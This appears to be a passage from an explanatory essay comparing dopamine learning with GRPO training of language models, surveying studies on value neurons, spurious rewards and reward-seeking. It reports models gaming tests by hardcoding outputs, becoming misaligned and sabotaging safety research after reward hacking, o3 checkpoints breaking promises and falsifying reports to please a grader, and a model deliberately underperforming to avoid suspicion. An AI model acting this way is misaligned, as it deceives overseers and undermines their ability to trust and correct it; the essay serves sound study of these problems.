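Suppose that two of the eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same reward of 1 has a different effect when more or fewer of the answers are correct:

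| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are correct, the model learns nothing from them, much as a fully expected drop of juice produces no dopamine burst.

Like PPO, the older method it modifies, GRPO limits how far one update can change the model. If the limit is 20 percent, the update stops pushing a token's probability further once the token is 20 percent more or less likely than it was when the model wrote the answer. A separate penalty discourages large drift from a reference copy of the model.

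Unlike GRPO, PPO has a critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the critic is typically as large as the model it helps to train, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that critics are hard to train for language models because usually only the last token gets a reward. Without a critic, GRPO lacks the part of the learner that neuroscientists compare to the ventral striatum. The group's average reward partly replaces the critic by estimating how often the model currently gets the question right, but the program calculates it only after grading and uses it only once.

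### The comparison point by point

The brain column below follows the standard account of dopamine, which leaves out some of the signals in the striatum.

| | Dopamine learning in the brain | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| What is known before the reward arrives | A cue calls up an expectation learned on earlier trials | No expectation is part of the method, and the program works out the average afterward |
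| Timing and number of signals | Many signals, moment by moment, which differ between regions | One number for each answer, after the answer ends |
| Source of the reward | Mostly innate circuits for things like food and thirst, and perhaps learned templates, as in birdsong | A grader outside the model, which people wrote or trained |
| Does a learned value estimate guide choices? | Probably, alongside planning and habit | Not by design, though the model may contain an estimate of its own |
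| Learning during use | Connections keep changing throughout life | Parameters usually stay fixed after training, but the model can use feedback in its prompt |
| How credit is assigned | Dopamine changes connections that were active at about the right moment | Every token in an answer gets the same advantage |

Feedback in the prompt can strongly influence a language model, as it did the network in the earlier example that tracked which of two levers gave more reward. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of temporal-difference learning in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3 70B when it was given reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. If this is right, a model that GRPO-style training updates with one number per answer can still compute something like the dopamine formula while it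 works, without any change to its parameters.

### One number for a thousand tokens

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticized how these methods assign credit. He compared it to sucking supervision through a straw, because the model may work for a long time and the training then uses a single final reward to strengthen everything it did, including the wrong turns. A person who solved a hard problem would review her work and decide which parts had gone well.

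The final grade gives the model little information per token. If a model gets a question right a quarter of the time, learning whether one answer was right provides about 0.8 bits. Averaged over a 1,000-token answer, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per token.

The training can still sort good steps from bad ones by averaging over many answers, as in the earlier example of the cough that came before the joke. Suppose two of the eight answers are correct, and one of those two begins with a false start. If three of the six wrong answers begin the same way, the total push on the false start is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. If four of them do, the total is about −0.58, and the false start becomes less likely. A useless step therefore doesn't keep becoming more likely just because it sometimes comes before a reward, though Karpathy is right that the method is wasteful.

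Grading each step would provide more information, but Karpathy warned that if the judge is another language model, the model being trained can learn to produce nonsense that the judge scores highly.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the missing value function in another interview with Patel a month later. A programmer who spends hours on an approach and sees that it won't work can learn from that without waiting for the project to fail. A good value function would let a model do the same. Sutskever suggested that emotions may be something like a human value function. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

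The case supports the idea that feelings help people choose, but it doesn't show that feelings estimate future reward. The salt-starved rats give reason to doubt that they do, because the rats' attraction to the lever reversed without new learning. An emotion might work more like κ, the bodily-state factor in Zhang's model. Sutskever thinks a value function speeds up learning but doesn't make possible anything that was impossible without it.

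### Neurons that track success

A model may already have an internal estimate of how well it is doing, even if its training method has no critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such an estimate. They use "neuron" to mean one of the thousands of numbers that make up a model's internal state at a given layer.

Researchers used temporal-difference learning to train a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the activations of all the neurons in a layer whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the inputs the probe relied on least, and its predictions hardly got worse even with less than 1 percent of the neurons left. They called the remaining neurons value neurons.

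To find "dopamine neurons", the researchers split the model's answers into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model continue from that point several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a prediction error of about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors, again from a small number of neurons. The activity of one neuron in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

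The value neurons' predictions are only moderately accurate. Before the model starts to answer, they score a question it will get right above one it will get wrong about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Question length alone achieves 62 percent, and it beat the value neurons in two of eight comparisons. The value neurons' accuracy rises above 80 percent by the end of the answer. For the dopamine neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged about 0.28 across layers in one model.

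Xu and colleagues also set the value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 trained with reinforcement fine-tuning. Before this change, the model solved 75.2 percent of 500 math problems.

| Neurons set to zero (1% of a layer) | Problems solved, average over four layers |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Chosen at random | 74.6% |
| Best for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
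| Chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding important connections | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in one layer cut accuracy on a reasoning test to 1.2 percent. Removing them also hurt performance on two other reasoning tests but made little difference on two tests of factual recall. On one of the recall tests, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 percent.

These results are good evidence that the neurons matter for reasoning, but weaker evidence that they hold an estimate of value. Deleting the critic of an actor-critic system after training would not change the actor's choices. The collapse to 1.2 percent suggests either that these neurons carry something else the model needs, or that the model uses its estimate of success to choose every token. Raising or lowering the estimate halfway through an answer would be a better test. If the estimate works like a value function, lowering it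 should make the model abandon a good approach, and raising it should make the model persist with a bad one.

Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. Probes trained on different answers might pick out different neurons, and some value neurons may be neurons with unusually large activity. As controls, they removed four known kinds of unusual neuron, which lowered the math score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons in the same layer. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that they say improved their understanding of the results.

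Reward probably didn't create the neurons in the model's "reward subsystem." Researchers found that the sets of value neurons in the original Qwen-2.5 and two versions that had gone through reinforcement fine-tuning overlapped by nearly 30 percent, against 0.5 percent by chance. So the model had learned much of this subsystem from text before it received a reward for a correct answer. A dopamine burst changes connections in the brain, whereas the signal from the model's "dopamine neurons" doesn't change its parameters. The researchers say that the names describe a similar computational role and don't imply a biological match.

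The signal did, however, help with math problems when models wrote four versions of each next paragraph and continued with the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Three models solved 72.3 percent of the problems on average this way, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random. Such scores could in principle supply the step-by-step feedback that Karpathy finds missing, but training on them would push the model to raise the scores as well as to reason better.

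### Rewards that carry no information

Reward can improve a model's results even when it carries no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specializes in mathematics, and replaced the correct grades with increasingly bad ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on a set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
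|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Changing the odds of the coin flip, even to one in a thousand, mostly affected how fast the model improved. When the reward was always zero, the model did not change.

With random rewards, the advantages of good and bad answers should cancel out over time. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. This limit can favor whatever the model already does often, because it restricts how far a common token's probability can fall but not how far it can rise. In a simplified example with a limit of 20 percent, an update can lower a token's probability from 0.9 only to 0.72, but can raise it all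 the way to 1, since that is an increase of only 11 percent. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the limit applies in both directions, at 0.08 and 0.12.

Qwen2.5-Math already reasoned by writing Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Training with any of the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90 percent or more.

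This habit can't account for the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, using code in 90 percent of answers would have raised the score from 49.4 to 57.6 percent, and using it every time, to 60.9 percent. Training with coin flips raised it to 70.8 percent.

Memory is one possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions during pretraining. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this explanation. On a 2024 math competition, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 points for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were too new for any of the models to have seen, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points,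 and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling. It counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training. Shao and colleagues found that the model was so sensitive to prompts that even an irrelevant one sometimes gave it a high score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's choices are and can't replace informative rewards.

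The original paper already showed that the effect depends on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse. According to the revised abstract, the gains in Qwen models from random rewards don't reflect "genuine capability improvements".

With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math was much like the simulated animal that learned only from action prediction errors. The animal had no good habit to strengthen and never learned its task, but the model started with a good habit, and strengthening it was enough to raise its score. Models without such a habit could not improve in the same way. A rising score during training is therefore not evidence that the reward taught the model the task, or that the model learned anything about what earned the reward.

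### Permission to cheat

A study at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that rewarding one narrow behavior can change how a model acts in unrelated situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks from the company's own training, some of which a model could pass by cheating. Researchers often call this form of specification gaming reward hacking. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research, although the training had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

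The researchers then changed only the instructions they gave the model during training. They added an inoculation prompt, which presents the unwanted behavior as acceptable in this case, for example by saying that the only aim is to pass the tests. Models trained with such a prompt still learned to cheat, but they did not become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the wider misalignment by preventing the cheating and by adding varied safety training, but the prompt was the most reliable of the remedies they tested.

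The grader rewarded the same behavior in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The likely explanation is that pretraining had linked cheating with other kinds of bad behavior. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions also strengthens those other behaviors, while rewarding it for cheating when told to does not. Similarly, a person who wins money by bluffing at poker doesn't usually become more willing to lie to her family. A rat pressing a lever can't be given this kind of context in words, so the experiment is hard to compare with animal research.

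Two later attempts to repeat the result came out differently. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models that learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only sometimes. The inoculation prompts had no measurable benefit, and a prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the most misalignment on average. One of the three researchers agreed, in a discussion of the results, that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

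Jose and Stastny (2026) did reproduce both findings in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass. It could, for example, end the program before the tests ran or write the expected outputs into its code. Runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned on average across ten measures, but runs with an inoculation prompt stayed about as well behaved as runs that never learned to cheat.

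Before the reward training, they also tried to change the model's view of cheating by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favorably, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. So a model's stated opinion of a behavior poorly predicted how rewarding that behavior would affect the model.

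Another set of documents did have an effect. It linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, and a model that later learned to cheat also gave consequences more weight when reasoning about ethics. Jose and Stastny think it is easier to create a new association than to undo one that pretraining has built up over far more text. They tested only one model and one set of problems, with four or five runs per condition.

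Their runs also show the effect of the group average. By the end of training, nearly every answer cheated, so the answers in a group all earned the same reward, the advantages fell to about zero and the model stopped changing. In the runs with the documents, misalignment stayed flat from then on. The model therefore changes mainly during the period when it cheats only some of the time, and further training adds little.

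It is less clear whether an inoculation prompt prevents misalignment or only hides it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that cheated almost every time during training with such a prompt but almost never once the researchers removed it, because they had learned to cheat when the prompt invited it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave models with misalignment that appears only in response to such triggers, so ordinary tests miss it. To check the Anthropic result for this, researchers would need to test the inoculated models on non-coding tasks, with prompts similar to the training prompt.

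## Does a language model want reward? Tests on OpenAI's o3 checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a model to write code and gives it a reward of 1 whenever its program passes some tests. People may say that the model "wants reward", but this combines three separate questions. The first is what signal trained the model, which here was the test results. The second is what the model's internal estimates predict. The value neurons in Qwen, for instance, predicted with moderate accuracy whether an answer would be right. The third is what the model acts to bring about, which could be a working program, passed tests, a high score or a pleased user.

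Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A student may guess her exam grade correctly without studying for the sake of the grade. Qwen2.5-Math improved even when its reward was decided by a coin flip it couldn't affect.

Neuroscientists separated "wanting" from "liking" in rats by changing one without changing the other. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published a comparable experiment on language models. They changed what a model believed about its grader and kept its tasks the same.

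### Four readings of one sentence

It might seem easier to read what the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of them mention reward. In a later look back at his 2022 essay, Turner lists four things that could lie behind a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X":

- The model uses "reward" loosely, as a word for doing well.
- It repeats a pattern from pretraining, where it read that AI systems reason about reward.
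- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It values reward for its own sake, which is what the 2022 essay argued against.

The same words are consistent with all four explanations, so we can't tell from the written reasoning which is right. A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

The term "reward hacking" also causes confusion because Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for two behaviors that Turner separates. In reward optimization, an AI system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended solution to its task, such as writing the expected test outputs into its code. Turner thinks that what people have seen in language models is almost entirely specification gaming. If he is right, those observations don't count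 against his claim that training won't produce systems that mainly pursue their reward signal.

A model could also optimize for reward without tampering, by choosing ordinary actions because it expects them to earn reward. Turner conceded that nobody had experimental data on this, since different motives can produce the same behavior and researchers had no reliable way to tell the motives apart.

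### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. The grader may be a program that scores answers in training, a test after training or a monitor that watches the model in use. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. Their behavior should differ if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

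The simplest way to create that belief is to state it in the prompt. In one test, the researchers asked a model from late in o3's training for a random odd number, and the prompt contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models can treat the conflict as a test, and in some transcripts a model that did so sided with the users or developers because it thought the real grader would want that. When the researchers used prompts to compare models from different stages of training, they found no consistent trend.

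They therefore trained the model further to give it the belief. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as company style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, written as if the belief were true. The documents described what someone rewards or prefers but never how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate what it read.

The beliefs were about three choices in Python programming that don't affect whether a program works. A programmer can build a list in one compact line, called a list comprehension, or with a loop. She can use single or double quotation marks, and she can catch errors or let the program stop when one occurs.

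Teaching the model only about the grader would not be enough, because a model that learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and began to write them might have inferred that users like them too. Early experiments confirmed this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership agreed with the law, and began to use them.

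Højmark and colleagues solved this by always giving the grader an opponent: OpenAI's leadership, the users of AI models, or an invented EU law that served as a control. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards a feature f and the opponent prefers its opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as a difference between two rates:

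grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the opponent prefers f

Three imaginary models show how to interpret it. The figures are the percentage of programs that use comprehensions.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90 | 10 | +80 |
| Follows the users | 10 | 90 | −80 |
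| Ignores both | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A model that already writes comprehensions 95 percent of the time can rise by at most 5 percentage points, so the researchers usually compare log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p, instead of percentages. With natural logarithms, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as about 0.4, while a rise from 90 to 98 percent counts as about 1.7.

This test helps distinguish between the possibilities on Turner's list. A model that uses the word "reward" loosely has no reason to change its quotation marks to suit the grader instead of the users. Neither does a model that repeats phrases from its pretraining, unless it imitates a reward-hungry AI thoroughly enough to act like one. The test can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to another goal, and the researchers' definition covers both.

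### From early to late in training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four came from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, and none had gone through safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task. Ten put the model in an ethically difficult situation, such as having the chance to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of its code.

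Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whoever the opponent was. The gaps between the other parties, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first:

| Task | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
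|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

The average almost certainly rose, but some tasks show no clear rise, and the gap against users on the ethical dilemmas probably shrank. The probabilities account only for the limited number of programs that each copy wrote. Each rate comes from a single trained copy, and training again on the same documents might give a somewhat different rate. The researchers repeated one case five times with a smaller model, and the rates stayed within six percentage points of each other. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger. All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one training run of one model.

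A more serious worry is that later checkpoints might think of the documents more often, and they did. Among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning on the ten ethically difficult tasks, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. The researchers still found an increase when they looked only at answers that recalled the claims correctly. But this check left very little data from the earliest checkpoint, at most 1.1 percent of its answers on any of the ten tasks.

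On the other four tasks, the grader's preferences appeared in the models' written reasoning far more often than anyone else's, which almost never appeared. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership wanted double ones, and it used single ones. This is a poor example of siding with the grader against the developers, because the developers' wishes never came up.

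The researchers have a partial answer. When they asked the o3 checkpoints directly, the models could usually say what each party preferred, so they had learned both beliefs. In other models, recall seemed to depend on what the model pursued. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly stated EU law's preference only 27 percent of the time when its documents also included the leadership's opposite preference, and every time when they did not. What a model recalls may itself be a sign of its motivation, just as a hungry person notices restaurants. Even so, the test would be more convincing if most answers showed the model weighing both preferences.

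### A promise to a supervisor

Choosing between quotation marks isn't a moral decision, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to finish a program. A supervisor will grant them only if the model promises never to use the file-editing tool, but the model can't finish the program without that tool, so it has to break its promise to succeed.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

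| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on who wanted it to be honest. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalled that the leadership treated a broken promise as a failure regardless of the result. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it.

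The documents did not make the late checkpoint dishonest, since it already broke the promise about as often before this extra training. Believing that the grader rewards finishing left the rate about the same, while believing that the grader rewards honesty cut it to 9 percent. In the second case, the model followed the grader by being honest, against what it believed its developers wanted. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because all of them discussed honesty.

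In a second task, the model had to either falsify a report to regulators or face bad consequences. The gap between the two copies was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. The researchers did not repeat the honesty tests with other pairs of parties, such as users against leadership, so these tests lack the control that makes the style results persuasive.

### Checking the method on other models

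To check that their method didn't always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

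On the other three kinds of task, however, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers think the training worked less well for this version than for the others, and that the original model already favored the grader. Both explanations are plausible, and the extra training did move the model toward users. But if a wrong answer can always be blamed on the model's training, the check can't fail, so the other two versions are better evidence for the method.

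Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks that they could pass by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, and their documents didn't mention the cheating. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favor for comprehensions in short Python problems:

| Model | Before Redwood's training | After |
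|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures agree with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5. The documents also described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to Kimi, a model from another company. The figure for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, the model as OpenAI released it, was 33 points, so the leaning toward the grader is not limited to checkpoints that have had no safety training.

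Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that it was aware of a grader. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. This links an internal estimate to action more clearly than the work on value neurons did. But the changes were mainly in style and presentation, and a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

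### Turner's published test

Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into one that pursues its reward signal. He has said in advance that he would admit he was wrong if a credible published result showed a trained system that met three conditions. First, given a clear choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, the system chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time, in varied situations. Second, this behavior comes from standard training, without instructions or examples that taught the system to maximize reward. Third, the system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

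The o3 result meets the training condition reasonably well. The documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader but contained no examples of an AI pursuing reward, and the model's leaning toward the grader grew during ordinary capabilities training.

The quotation-mark example doesn't meet the condition about choices, because a program works equally well with single or double quotation marks and the model gave up nothing to please the grader. The 87 percent figure is above Turner's threshold, but in that case the grader rewarded finishing the task, so seeking reward and doing the task led to the same behavior. The request for an odd number comes closer to meeting the condition, because the model gave up the task to get the reward. However, that test put the grader's preference in the prompt, and the researchers selected the published transcript. Across their tests designed to reveal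 reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts.

The models in the main experiment also didn't try to change how they got their reward. Some o3 checkpoints opened the grading program to see what it checked, in up to a third of the samples on certain tests, but they didn't alter it. Højmark and colleagues mention a case closer to deception, though a single case doesn't establish a reliable tendency. Claude Mythos Preview got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

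So Turner's prediction still stands, but partly because the test is stricter than his definition of reward optimization. That definition includes choosing ordinary actions for the sake of reward, yet a model that did so every time, without tampering or deception, would not meet his third condition. The 2026 experiment provides evidence about the kind of behavior for which he had said there was none.

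Turner's evidence against tampering is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which gradually led a model toward changing its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, or roughly 0.02 percent. His point would hold even if the number were several times higher. The experiment shows that tampering was rare in that model and setting, where the model could see that its reward function was broken, but it doesn't measure how often models choose ordinary actions to please a grader.

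Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he argued that for reward to become a system's main goal, it would have to do so early in reinforcement learning, before the system knew what reward was. People, likewise, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may reason about reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner adds that a model may have absorbed the stereotype of a clever AI that always pursues reward, and may act it out because it considers itself clever.

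For this reason he makes a separate prediction about what would cause the behavior. Even if a system met his three conditions, he would want evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause. Repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI would be one way to get that evidence, but nobody has run the o3 test on such a model.

The researchers could next change the documents slightly, teaching one copy of the model that the grader rewards an empty file while users want a working program, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy handed in empty files, it would be giving up the task for reward, and a result above 70 percent across varied tasks would meet Turner's first condition.

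### Other motives that look the same

Some people who use current models every day doubt that reward-seeking describes what they see. A model may claim success too readily and keep doing so after a user says he dislikes it. A model flexibly pursuing approval would adapt to him. This behavior looks more like a leftover habit, like the lever pressing of Adams's overtrained rats.

The o3 experiment is evidence against this explanation for the models it tested, because no habit from training could have prepared them for a made-up preference about quotation marks. It doesn't show what released models do in ordinary conversations. Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kind of task they tested, mostly short coding problems like those used in training.

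The model might also behave this way without wanting anything, by guessing what a task is meant to measure and acting as it thinks the tester expects. People in psychology experiments often do this when they guess a study's purpose. A language model has read about graders and safety tests, so it may make similar guesses, and training strengthens the guessing because correct guesses earn more reward. If so, the behavior should fade when nothing in the situation resembles a test. An experimenter could check this by giving the copies with opposite beliefs ordinary requests, such as help with a family budget spreadsheet, and seeing whether the grader gap disappears.

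Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that could do equally well in training. It asks what each would do in an honest test, where developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated copy of the system. The last column follows from these descriptions:

| Motive | What it pursues | What it would do if it believed the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | A high reward for the current task | Set its reward to the maximum |
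| Return on the action | The future reward credited to its current action | Set its reward to the maximum, if that action earns the credit |
| Influence through deployment | Having its way of behaving carry over into the model that developers use | Refuse, to avoid being replaced |
| Scheming | Some later outcome, with deployment as the means | Refuse, for the same reason |
| A bundle of narrower motives | Many things, such as passed tests and tidy answers | Depends on which motives the offer triggers |

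Any of these motives could produce a grader gap. If a model gets one reward at the end of each task and future rewards are not discounted, the return on every action equals the reward for the whole task, so a model that pursues the return behaves like one that pursues the reward. A scheming model would also follow the grader, because a low score might lead developers to change the model.

A test with an honest offer could separate some of these motives, but only if the model believes the offer. It has good reason not to, since developers could interrupt it as soon as it misbehaved and train it to behave differently. Redwood Research also warns against training models on such tests. If developers penalize a model for setting its reward to the maximum, it may stop pursuing reward. But it may instead start pursuing influence, or keep pursuing reward and learn not to trust the offer.
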